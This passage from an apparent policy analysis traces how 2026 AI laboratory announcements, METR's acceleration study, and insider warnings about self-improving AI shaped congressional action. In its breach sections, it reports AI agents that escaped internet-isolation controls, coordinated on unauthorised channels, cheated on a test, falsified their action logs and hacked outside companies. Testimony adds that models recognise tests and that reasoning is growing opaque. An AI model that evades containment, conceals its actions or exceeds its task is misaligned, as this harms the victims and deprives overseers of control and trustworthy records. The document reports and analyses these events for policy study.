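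| 2025 | Trump's return to office and DeepSeek's model | The administration and companies opposed to regulation; Anthropic and advocacy groups on the other side | Losing to China; superintelligence and automated AI research, mostly within that rivalry | The executive order revoked; no federal law on loss of control; the moratorium on state laws rejected; SB 53 in California |

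## How laboratory announcements reached lawmakers

Most research on AI self-improvement takes place inside a few companies, so in 2026 members of Congress learned about it mainly from what those companies and their employees chose to publish. Some members named the document they were answering. Others wrote about the same subject in the week a document came out without naming it, and may not have read it. Comparing dates and wording helps to show whether they had.

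### Anthropic's June post and Senator Banks

In early June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which it reported how much of the company's code Claude writes and warned that AI systems might soon develop their successors without people. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) covered the post on 5 June. Jack Clark, who had discussed the same prospect with House members a year earlier, told the newsletter that Anthropic wanted to "socialize the concept and basically give people a sense of what's coming".

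The same day, Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had written to the Trump administration about AI that could improve itself without human intervention. He wanted agencies to factor that risk into any voluntary federal testing of the most advanced models. President Trump had issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, which Banks described as a blueprint for dealing with other national security risks. The order gave Banks another occasion for writing, so the timing may not reflect cause and effect.

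Senator Jim Banks had also raised the subject before Anthropic's post appeared. In March he wrote to the Secretary of War about a Pentagon committee that Congress had ordered to study advanced AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). His mid-May letter to five senior officials went much further (full text in Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He called the point at which AI systems outperform humans at making breakthroughs in AI and developing more powerful AI "potentially the most meaningful threshold articulated thus far". He asked what expertise the government would need to assess models for loss of control and for automated AI research. He also asked which incidents companies should have to report, and what would happen if a company chose not to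 share information under a voluntary agreement.

Anthropic's Mythos model, which had advanced cybersecurity abilities, prompted the May letter. Banks mentioned the model repeatedly and used it to argue that the discussion should extend "well beyond cyber". On the day he wrote, a group of House members sent the National Cyber Director a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), about AI systems that discover and exploit software vulnerabilities faster than existing processes can handle. Axios called this a familiar pattern in which a laboratory releases a frighteningly powerful model, officials scramble, states advance laws, and Congress then looks for a federal standard.

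He wrote in his letter that "America must reach this threshold before the PRC," and a paragraph later he said there were unresolved questions about whether anyone could keep powerful AI systems under control. The House hearing of June 2025 contained the same tension.

Anthropic's post therefore cannot have introduced Banks to automated AI research. It may have given him a reason to return to the subject, but the dates fit a response to the executive order at least as well. The post is also unlikely to have prompted the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, unveiled on 4 June. The draft ran to 269 pages, which suggests that work on it began before the post appeared.

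Borrowed wording is easier to trace in Banks's letter of 5 August, reproduced in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks quoted a report by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, on what it called the "undisclosed-models loophole", meaning that existing policy does not address models known only to a company's staff. He credited the think tank for the concept and took his examples from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their models had gained access to other organisations' systems during internal work. He also asked when companies expected AI systems to substantially accelerate AI research.

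Anthropic was also lobbying more directly. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Amodei responded to the June executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. Governments could then block high-risk deployments on several grounds, including autonomous self-improvement. Banks and Amodei both wanted tests for self-improvement that month, though Banks was asking about voluntary ones.

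### The employees' letter and a House bill

The link is much better documented for *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. More than 1,100 of them had signed it when it came out in July 2026, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

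The signatories did not say what pacing would involve or argue in detail that it was necessary. The Institute for Progress (IFP) split the request into three claims and tested each: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response.

As empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, IFP cited the Anthropic project on an open safety problem. Claude agents achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. IFP also cited a simple forecast by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, that AI systems would carry out over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested 2028 for full automation. Even 2032 is soon given how long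 legislation usually takes, but both dates rest on extrapolation.

IFP supported the second claim with qualitative arguments. Besides loss of control, it named two risks: new means of attack might appear before anyone has built defences, and a widening gap between the AI a company uses internally and the AI everyone else has would concentrate power in that company. IFP thought these risks were plausible enough to act on but hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

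IFP wrote the most about pacing, which it considered too vague to serve as a policy. It proposed a conditional version, in which officials and companies would first agree which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and at what level. A company that crossed that level would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research, to defences against misuse, or to spreading the AI that already exists. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP also worried that, without such a plan, a frightened public might demand action after an accident and get a crude measure, such as a ban on data centres.

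On 29 August George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how well AI systems can do AI research. The sponsors said the bill "responds directly to Pacing the Frontier" (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). They did not mention IFP, whose analysis is better read as commentary on the letter than as a step between the letter and the bill.

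The press release also described the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, before it mentioned the employees. The breach helps explain the bill's timing but not its subject, because the OpenAI agents involved were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation, not building a successor. Someone who knew only about the breach would probably have written a bill about containment. The idea of measuring how much research AI systems do came from people inside the laboratories, or from others who had listened to them.

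The bill also does less than the employees had requested. They had asked for tools that governments could use to control the pace of research internationally, while the bill provides for measuring it in the United States. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* quotes Whitesides as saying that Washington was "essentially flying blind". Harrigan's office added two days later that participation in the evaluations would stay voluntary and that companies would face no new mandates. This was perhaps the most that a Democrat and a Republican could agree on within weeks. It is also a sensible first step if one accepts IFP's view that nobody can set a threshold without better data, although a company that found the questions inconvenient could decline to take part.

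### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. He urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and said Anthropic would give outside evaluators access to its systems. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

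Members of Congress replied the same day. Ro Khanna of California, who had asked Clark about mandatory checks in 2025, said in a video that Amodei "doesn't go nearly far enough", as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported. He compared AI executives to a priesthood speaking Latin, asked Amodei to give his own estimate of the probability of doom, and complained that the essay did not say the obvious, "that we need to stop, ban self-improving AI". Khanna asked for a prohibition and criminal penalties, whereas Amodei had proposed that companies slow down.

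Ted Lieu thanked Amodei for his leadership, then asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models "now and in the future". In July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the Texan who had asked about automated research at the China committee's hearing, had introduced a bill requiring that capability. Lieu was attaching a proposal he already had to a problem that had suddenly attracted attention, as Kingdon would expect of a policy entrepreneur.

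On Sunday, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said that "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping", in remarks quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted decisive action to slow development, "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". Both men gave the warning weight because it came from the makers of the technology. The argument was decades old, and Altman had signed a statement about extinction in 2023, but in September 2026 the chief executives also publicly agreed that their own industry should go slower.

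The essay accounts for only part of lawmakers' response. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry on 8 September with a public warning. On 11 September, the day before the essay appeared, a group of House Democrats led by Sam Liccardo of California had written to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to demand that the House stay in session until it passed safeguards. Three days after the essay, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders for legislation. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, they based their case on an independent review of the Hugging Face breach and on the companies' disclosures of incidents. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who already had their own bill, were pressing congressional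 leaders for a vote that week.

Republican leaders rejected the request. Johnson told CNN that the country would lose the race with China if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI. Trump wrote on 14 September that AI needed no guardrails except a strong and smart president, and he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Support from the chief executives of the leading laboratories made the subject respectable in Congress, but it did not persuade the people who controlled the legislative calendar.

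### Anthropic's delay and the essay of 30 November

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, after the midterm elections and eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it he made requests to Congress and described what Anthropic was doing itself. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

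*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes other measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improved. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said it might get longer.

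Amodei argued that a six-week delay was "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports his estimate that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic could therefore lose a noticeable part of any lead. The delay does not stop its other research, including work on models it has already trained.

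The 14-day rule is more closely aimed at AI self-improvement, because it interrupts the loop in which each new model helps to build the next. Its effect depends on how often the company finishes a model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed three training runs between July and October 2026. If each had advanced the frontier, the rule would have kept the newest model out of self-improvement research for about six weeks of those four months. Researchers could presumably have kept using the previous model, which would make the rule less disruptive but also less effective at slowing the research. Outsiders have no obvious way to check that the company complies.

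Amodei asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, testing by the government or third parties, and evaluators inside companies with access similar to that of employees. He also wanted the law to slow AI self-improvement across the industry, with limits on training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities before safety has caught up. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further in most areas.

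Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay later that day. They wrote that AI development must preserve "humanity's control over its own future", and proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI systems should surpass human intelligence. In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

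The day after the essays appeared, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That fits the White House's response better than OpenAI's. Other companies were still treating AI self-improvement as an achievement. On 29 November, as Constantin noted, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement with the advance in its latest Gemini model.

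### How solid the laboratories' figures are

The companies supported their warnings with numbers. Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, measures code output more than research progress. A model can write most of the code while people decide what to build and judge whether it worked. If researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI does 80% of that part instantly, they save 24% of their time and work about 1.3 times as fast. They would work five times as fast only if they spent all their time writing code.

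In September Anthropic published a more direct measure of AI self-improvement, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic decided what counts as leading and used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work.

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Here too, the company had defined the goal and measured the result itself. People still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

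The argument for an intelligence explosion requires AI progress to be getting faster, and none of these figures shows whether it is. Anthropic did not find a sustained twofold acceleration, according to the system card (a report on capabilities and risks) that it published with its Claude Opus 5.5 model in September. Cunningham and colleagues concluded the same month that the feedback loops between AI and AI research were not yet self-sustaining. Epoch AI's index, which relies on models that outsiders can test, had shown no recent speed-up as of August.

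#### METR's investigation

METR published the most informative evidence on 5 November. Anthropic had given METR's researchers about eleven weeks of access to internal data, including unreleased models' results, and let them interview staff. The researchers estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other sources of error, they thought the true figure for well-specified tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

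METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading of those numbers, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without using AI. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would matter more soon.

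The finding supersedes the one in Anthropic's September system card. It also suggests why people who looked only at public models saw so little acceleration. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public record fits a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged trend. That interpretation fails once the unreleased models are included. This matters to lawmakers as much as the number itself, because they would not have learned of the acceleration by watching what companies sell.

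METR's result has weaknesses, most of which METR listed. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. If the estimates were right, most of the individual gain did not reach the company as a whole.

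More seriously, readers cannot check METR's analysis. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but was not confident of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the material was commercially sensitive and publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

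METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It is more independent than an in-house team but less independent than a regulator that can demand documents. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as implying that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, and Anthropic later said that it had.

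So by December there was reasonable evidence that AI was speeding up research at one company, by an uncertain amount. That does not refute Cunningham and colleagues, because a company can double its pace and stay there, whereas in an intelligence explosion the pace would keep rising. One year of data from one company is not enough to tell which is happening.

Congress could not get a better answer from the executive branch. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let it publish research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

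### Warning, advertisement or bid for protection

Sceptics argue that AI companies have commercial reasons to publicise the dangers of their own products. Testing, audits and resident evaluators cost money, and a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public, can afford them more easily than a new competitor. A general slow-down would also tend to keep the present leaders ahead, and saying that a model can nearly build its successor suggests to investors that it is extremely valuable. Yann LeCun had accused laboratory chiefs of seeking favourable rules in 2023, and the timing of events in 2026 gave sceptics further grounds for suspicion. METR's investigation took place while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, which later rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading does not show why people bought, but it does suggest that a company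 can announce a delay without losing shareholders' confidence.

Trump asked when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to disregard them. But if the rules really would ruin the companies, it is hard to see the leaders' call for them as a bid for protection.

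People who believe the companies point to what the companies have given up. Anthropic postponed a model, held back releases and reassigned senior staff from work that earns it money. Amodei also opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further, although a company mainly interested in convenience would normally prefer one set of rules. Groups that don't sell AI, including the America First Policy Institute and IFP, share the concern, and IFP explicitly warned against regulation that concentrates power in a small set of companies. The 1,300 employees are a less clear case, since many presumably own shares in their employers.

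Both explanations can be partly true of the same company, and several facts fit either. For example, Anthropic may have requested amendments to SB 1047 to make the law workable or to escape its strictest parts.

Better evidence would come from situations in which the two motives lead to different behaviour. One may arise in January 2027, if Anthropic's safety work is unfinished and a rival has just released a stronger model. A company interested in publicity would resume training on schedule and announce success. The amendments that companies request when a bill reaches a committee would also be evidence, especially if they involve liability, exemptions for small developers, or a regulator's power to block a model the company has already paid to train. It would also help to compare what executives tell Congress about danger with what they tell shareholders, who can sue over misleading statements.

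Anthropic could also let CAISI read the redacted parts of METR's report in confidence. Officials could then check the evidence for the acceleration without showing competitors how to achieve it.

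## How incidents and insiders' warnings reached lawmakers

Lawmakers had to take the laboratories' figures on AI self-improvement largely on trust, and the danger the companies described had not yet occurred. In the summer of 2026, Congress learned that AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, had broken into the systems of real organisations. Then people who built such models said publicly that the technology could kill everyone.

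A member of Congress can cite a break-in without deciding whom to believe, because it has a victim, a date and logs that investigators can examine. But a break-in is evidence only of what has already happened. An insider can describe a future danger, though lawmakers then have to judge whether that person is honest and knows enough to be right.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. During an internal cybersecurity test, the models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. No person directed the attack, and OpenAI did not know about it for roughly a week.

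Senators had already written to the executive branch about an AI cyberattack. In December 2025, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, asked the National Cyber Director about a campaign against 30 targets in which Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, as MeriTalk's *Senators Sound Alarm After First AI-Driven Cyberattack Hits 30 Targets* reported. Anthropic believed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers ran that campaign, so it was a case of people misusing a tool. In July 2026, however, the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

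*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, is the fullest public account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, also a non-profit. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and examined events between 26 June and 13 July.

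OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, intending them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. MeriTalk reported that the investigators found successful fakes, which they described as small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that the agents had worked out how to cheat on the test and then spent days hiding it. He said the break-in was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort, as quoted in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

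Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Sam Altman that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" did not amount to public release. He also noted that the investigators could not rule out errors in their own AI-assisted analysis. The investigators had written that, apart from exceptions they listed, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Casar's complaint about the investigation's scope was stronger, since Reuters reported within two weeks that OpenAI's agents had also used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate.

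KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by three other companies. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

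Because four companies were involved, lawmakers could hardly blame the problem on carelessness at OpenAI. But all of these cases happened during cybersecurity testing, when the models' task was to find and exploit weaknesses, so they are weaker evidence of how the models behave on other tasks.

### What followed in Congress

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran presented their AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement (Baeza Garcia, 2026, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The same week, six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models. Two days is little time to draft a bill, so some of the text in these proposals probably existed already. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed government testing before OpenAI's disclosure, and afterwards said the incident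 was "precisely why" the country needed it (Henrys, in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*).

Other members used the breach to raise dangers that had little to do with it. At a hearing about a week after the disclosure, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, described the attack and then immediately discussed viruses and toxins that AI could design, according to remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. On 10 August, Casar and 18 colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings with Altman and Dario Amodei. They cited the escapes, but also the millions of workers AI might displace (MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*).

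On 4 September, state legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" and asked the leading companies for an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported.

#### Hawley's investigation

Casar's group had asked OpenAI for its internal logs by 24 August, and the company handed over some of them a week late. The group could do little about that, because members of the minority party do not control committees. Josh Hawley, who controlled a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September that OpenAI had been "reckless" to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour. He asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. One question was about every occasion since the company's founding on which its agents had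 compromised a test environment or an outside system.

Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman separately on the same day. In the letter (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026), he described a "more sprawling and significant campaign" to evade safeguards than OpenAI had disclosed. He was also troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit.

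Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) called Hawley's probe a mild concession to growing opposition to the industry and doubted that OpenAI would comply. The company's record with the House made that doubt reasonable. Still, within three weeks the investigation led to a public hearing, which Casar had requested unsuccessfully in August.

#### The ten members' letter

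Ten House members who regularly work on AI policy wrote to their leaders on 15 September that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents by companies, and that it "may not receive another warning shot". Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the effort. The three Republicans who signed were Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

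Though their letter was alarmed, they made a modest request, asking the House to advance dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already reported, along with others ready for committee. They said critical infrastructure and the financial system needed protecting. The press release from Rep. Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), attributes warnings of "existential risks" to leaders and researchers at AI companies, but the passages it quotes from the letter are about "more serious incidents" of the same kind.

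By 17 September, 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards, according to Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026). Johnson instead cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Insiders had warned Congress before. In September 2024 Blumenthal chaired a hearing on "Insiders' Perspectives" at which former OpenAI and Google staff testified. He praised them as people of conscience, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. The hearing did not lead to a law.

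On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that their researchers sincerely thought AI "could kill us all" before 2030. He thought avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

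Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, replied that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the risk from present models was low but he worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

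Coxon's warning was more credible because he owned no Anthropic shares. He had left after four months, and employees must stay for six before their shares vest. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as a former employee's grievance.

But although giving up shares shows that Coxon was sincere, it does not show that he was right. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. On CNN he said, "Right now there's no risk of extinction". He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher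 Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

#### Three days of reactions

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by the morning of 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, and Lieu promoted his kill switch. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said he and Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Moran, Lieu's Republican partner, was more restrained and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

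Reuters found that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings by laboratory staff, because it included lawmakers who do not often speak forcefully in debates about AI. Its report, carried in BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), also lists Ted Cruz, who had attacked European-style AI rules the year before. Cruz said on the television programme *The View* that he was working on a bill about AI's "catastrophic risks" with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Coxon cannot have inspired that bill, because Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

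Coxon's post probably spread more widely because it came after the breach. He cited the breach as a warning shot that made agreements between US companies on the pace of development more feasible. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements the day after he resigned, so lawmakers who spoke up that week were reacting to several events.

The senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Axios anonymously, "I think he's wrong," referring to Coxon, and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about AI when the panel could do it for them.

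That scepticism is reasonable for someone who hears alarming forecasts from many quarters and cannot check them. But it does not answer Coxon's claim that people who build AI believe it could cause extinction. At least two of his colleagues confirmed that they believed this, though neither his resignation nor their posts could establish whether they were right.

### Expert briefings in the Senate

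Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September, with an hour for three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, Cotra and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When he announced it, he mentioned both the recent incident and the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders had scheduled nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

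Hinton and Tegmark had warned about extinction for years. Cotra could also describe what she had found at OpenAI. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she had called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. All three speakers took the danger seriously, so senators who wanted the opposing case had to ask someone else.

Hawley's subcommittee held its public hearing on 30 September. He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

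#### Kokotajlo's testimony

Daniel Kokotajlo linked the breach to automated AI research more explicitly than any other witness. He worked at OpenAI forecasting the future of AI, resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. He published his opening remarks as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

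Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, and he put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50%. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand agents, while automated research would involve swarms hundreds of times larger. People now direct AI systems roughly as managers direct staff, but Kokotajlo forecast that they would become more like a board of directors, dependent on explanations written by the systems they were supposed to oversee. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

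Kokotajlo then said that the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned task and carried it out anyway, although they had apparently been through some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. He expected such failures to become harder to notice because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, people are losing the ability to follow the models' written reasoning, and the models are getting better at hacking, which could help them hide what they had done.

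Kokotajlo recommended more transparency and less computing power for AI research. On transparency, he said there had been several rogue swarms, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident. He also cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

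#### The other witnesses

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, also expected fully automated AI researchers within about two years. He wanted independent evaluation throughout a model's development, including while its developer uses it internally. Gallego asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn knew of no reliable technical solution.

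Painter was more cautious about the future. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he argued mainly that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people "have actually observed from AI systems". He urged companies and the government to publish more about models' capabilities, safeguards and incidents. He also warned that agents work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

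The remaining two witnesses discussed dangers that do not depend on self-improvement. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that existing negligence and product-liability law could hold AI companies liable, but that hacking statutes often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software. He proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms whether or not it was careless. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial systems, described an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that AI makes known attack methods faster and easier, and that many small utilities lack the staff to defend themselves.

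Hawley concluded that "if you break it, you pay for it". He planned a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ernst and Rick Scott of Florida, both Republicans, stressed competition with China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught between concerns about liability and competition. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

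### From a break-in to self-improving AI

In the breach, agents acted outside their authority, but they did not build a more capable successor. The breach therefore does not by itself justify a fear of AI self-improvement, and many lawmakers who drew that fear from it gave no further argument.

After setting out OpenAI's failures, Hawley told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had publicly given a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade (quoted in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*). In the posts the press quoted at length, only Hubinger gave that number, and he had said his worry was not about present models. When Casar announced his bill with Sanders, he argued for banning superintelligence on the grounds that companies cannot properly control present models. That is a coherent precaution, but it assumes that control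 will not improve as capabilities do.

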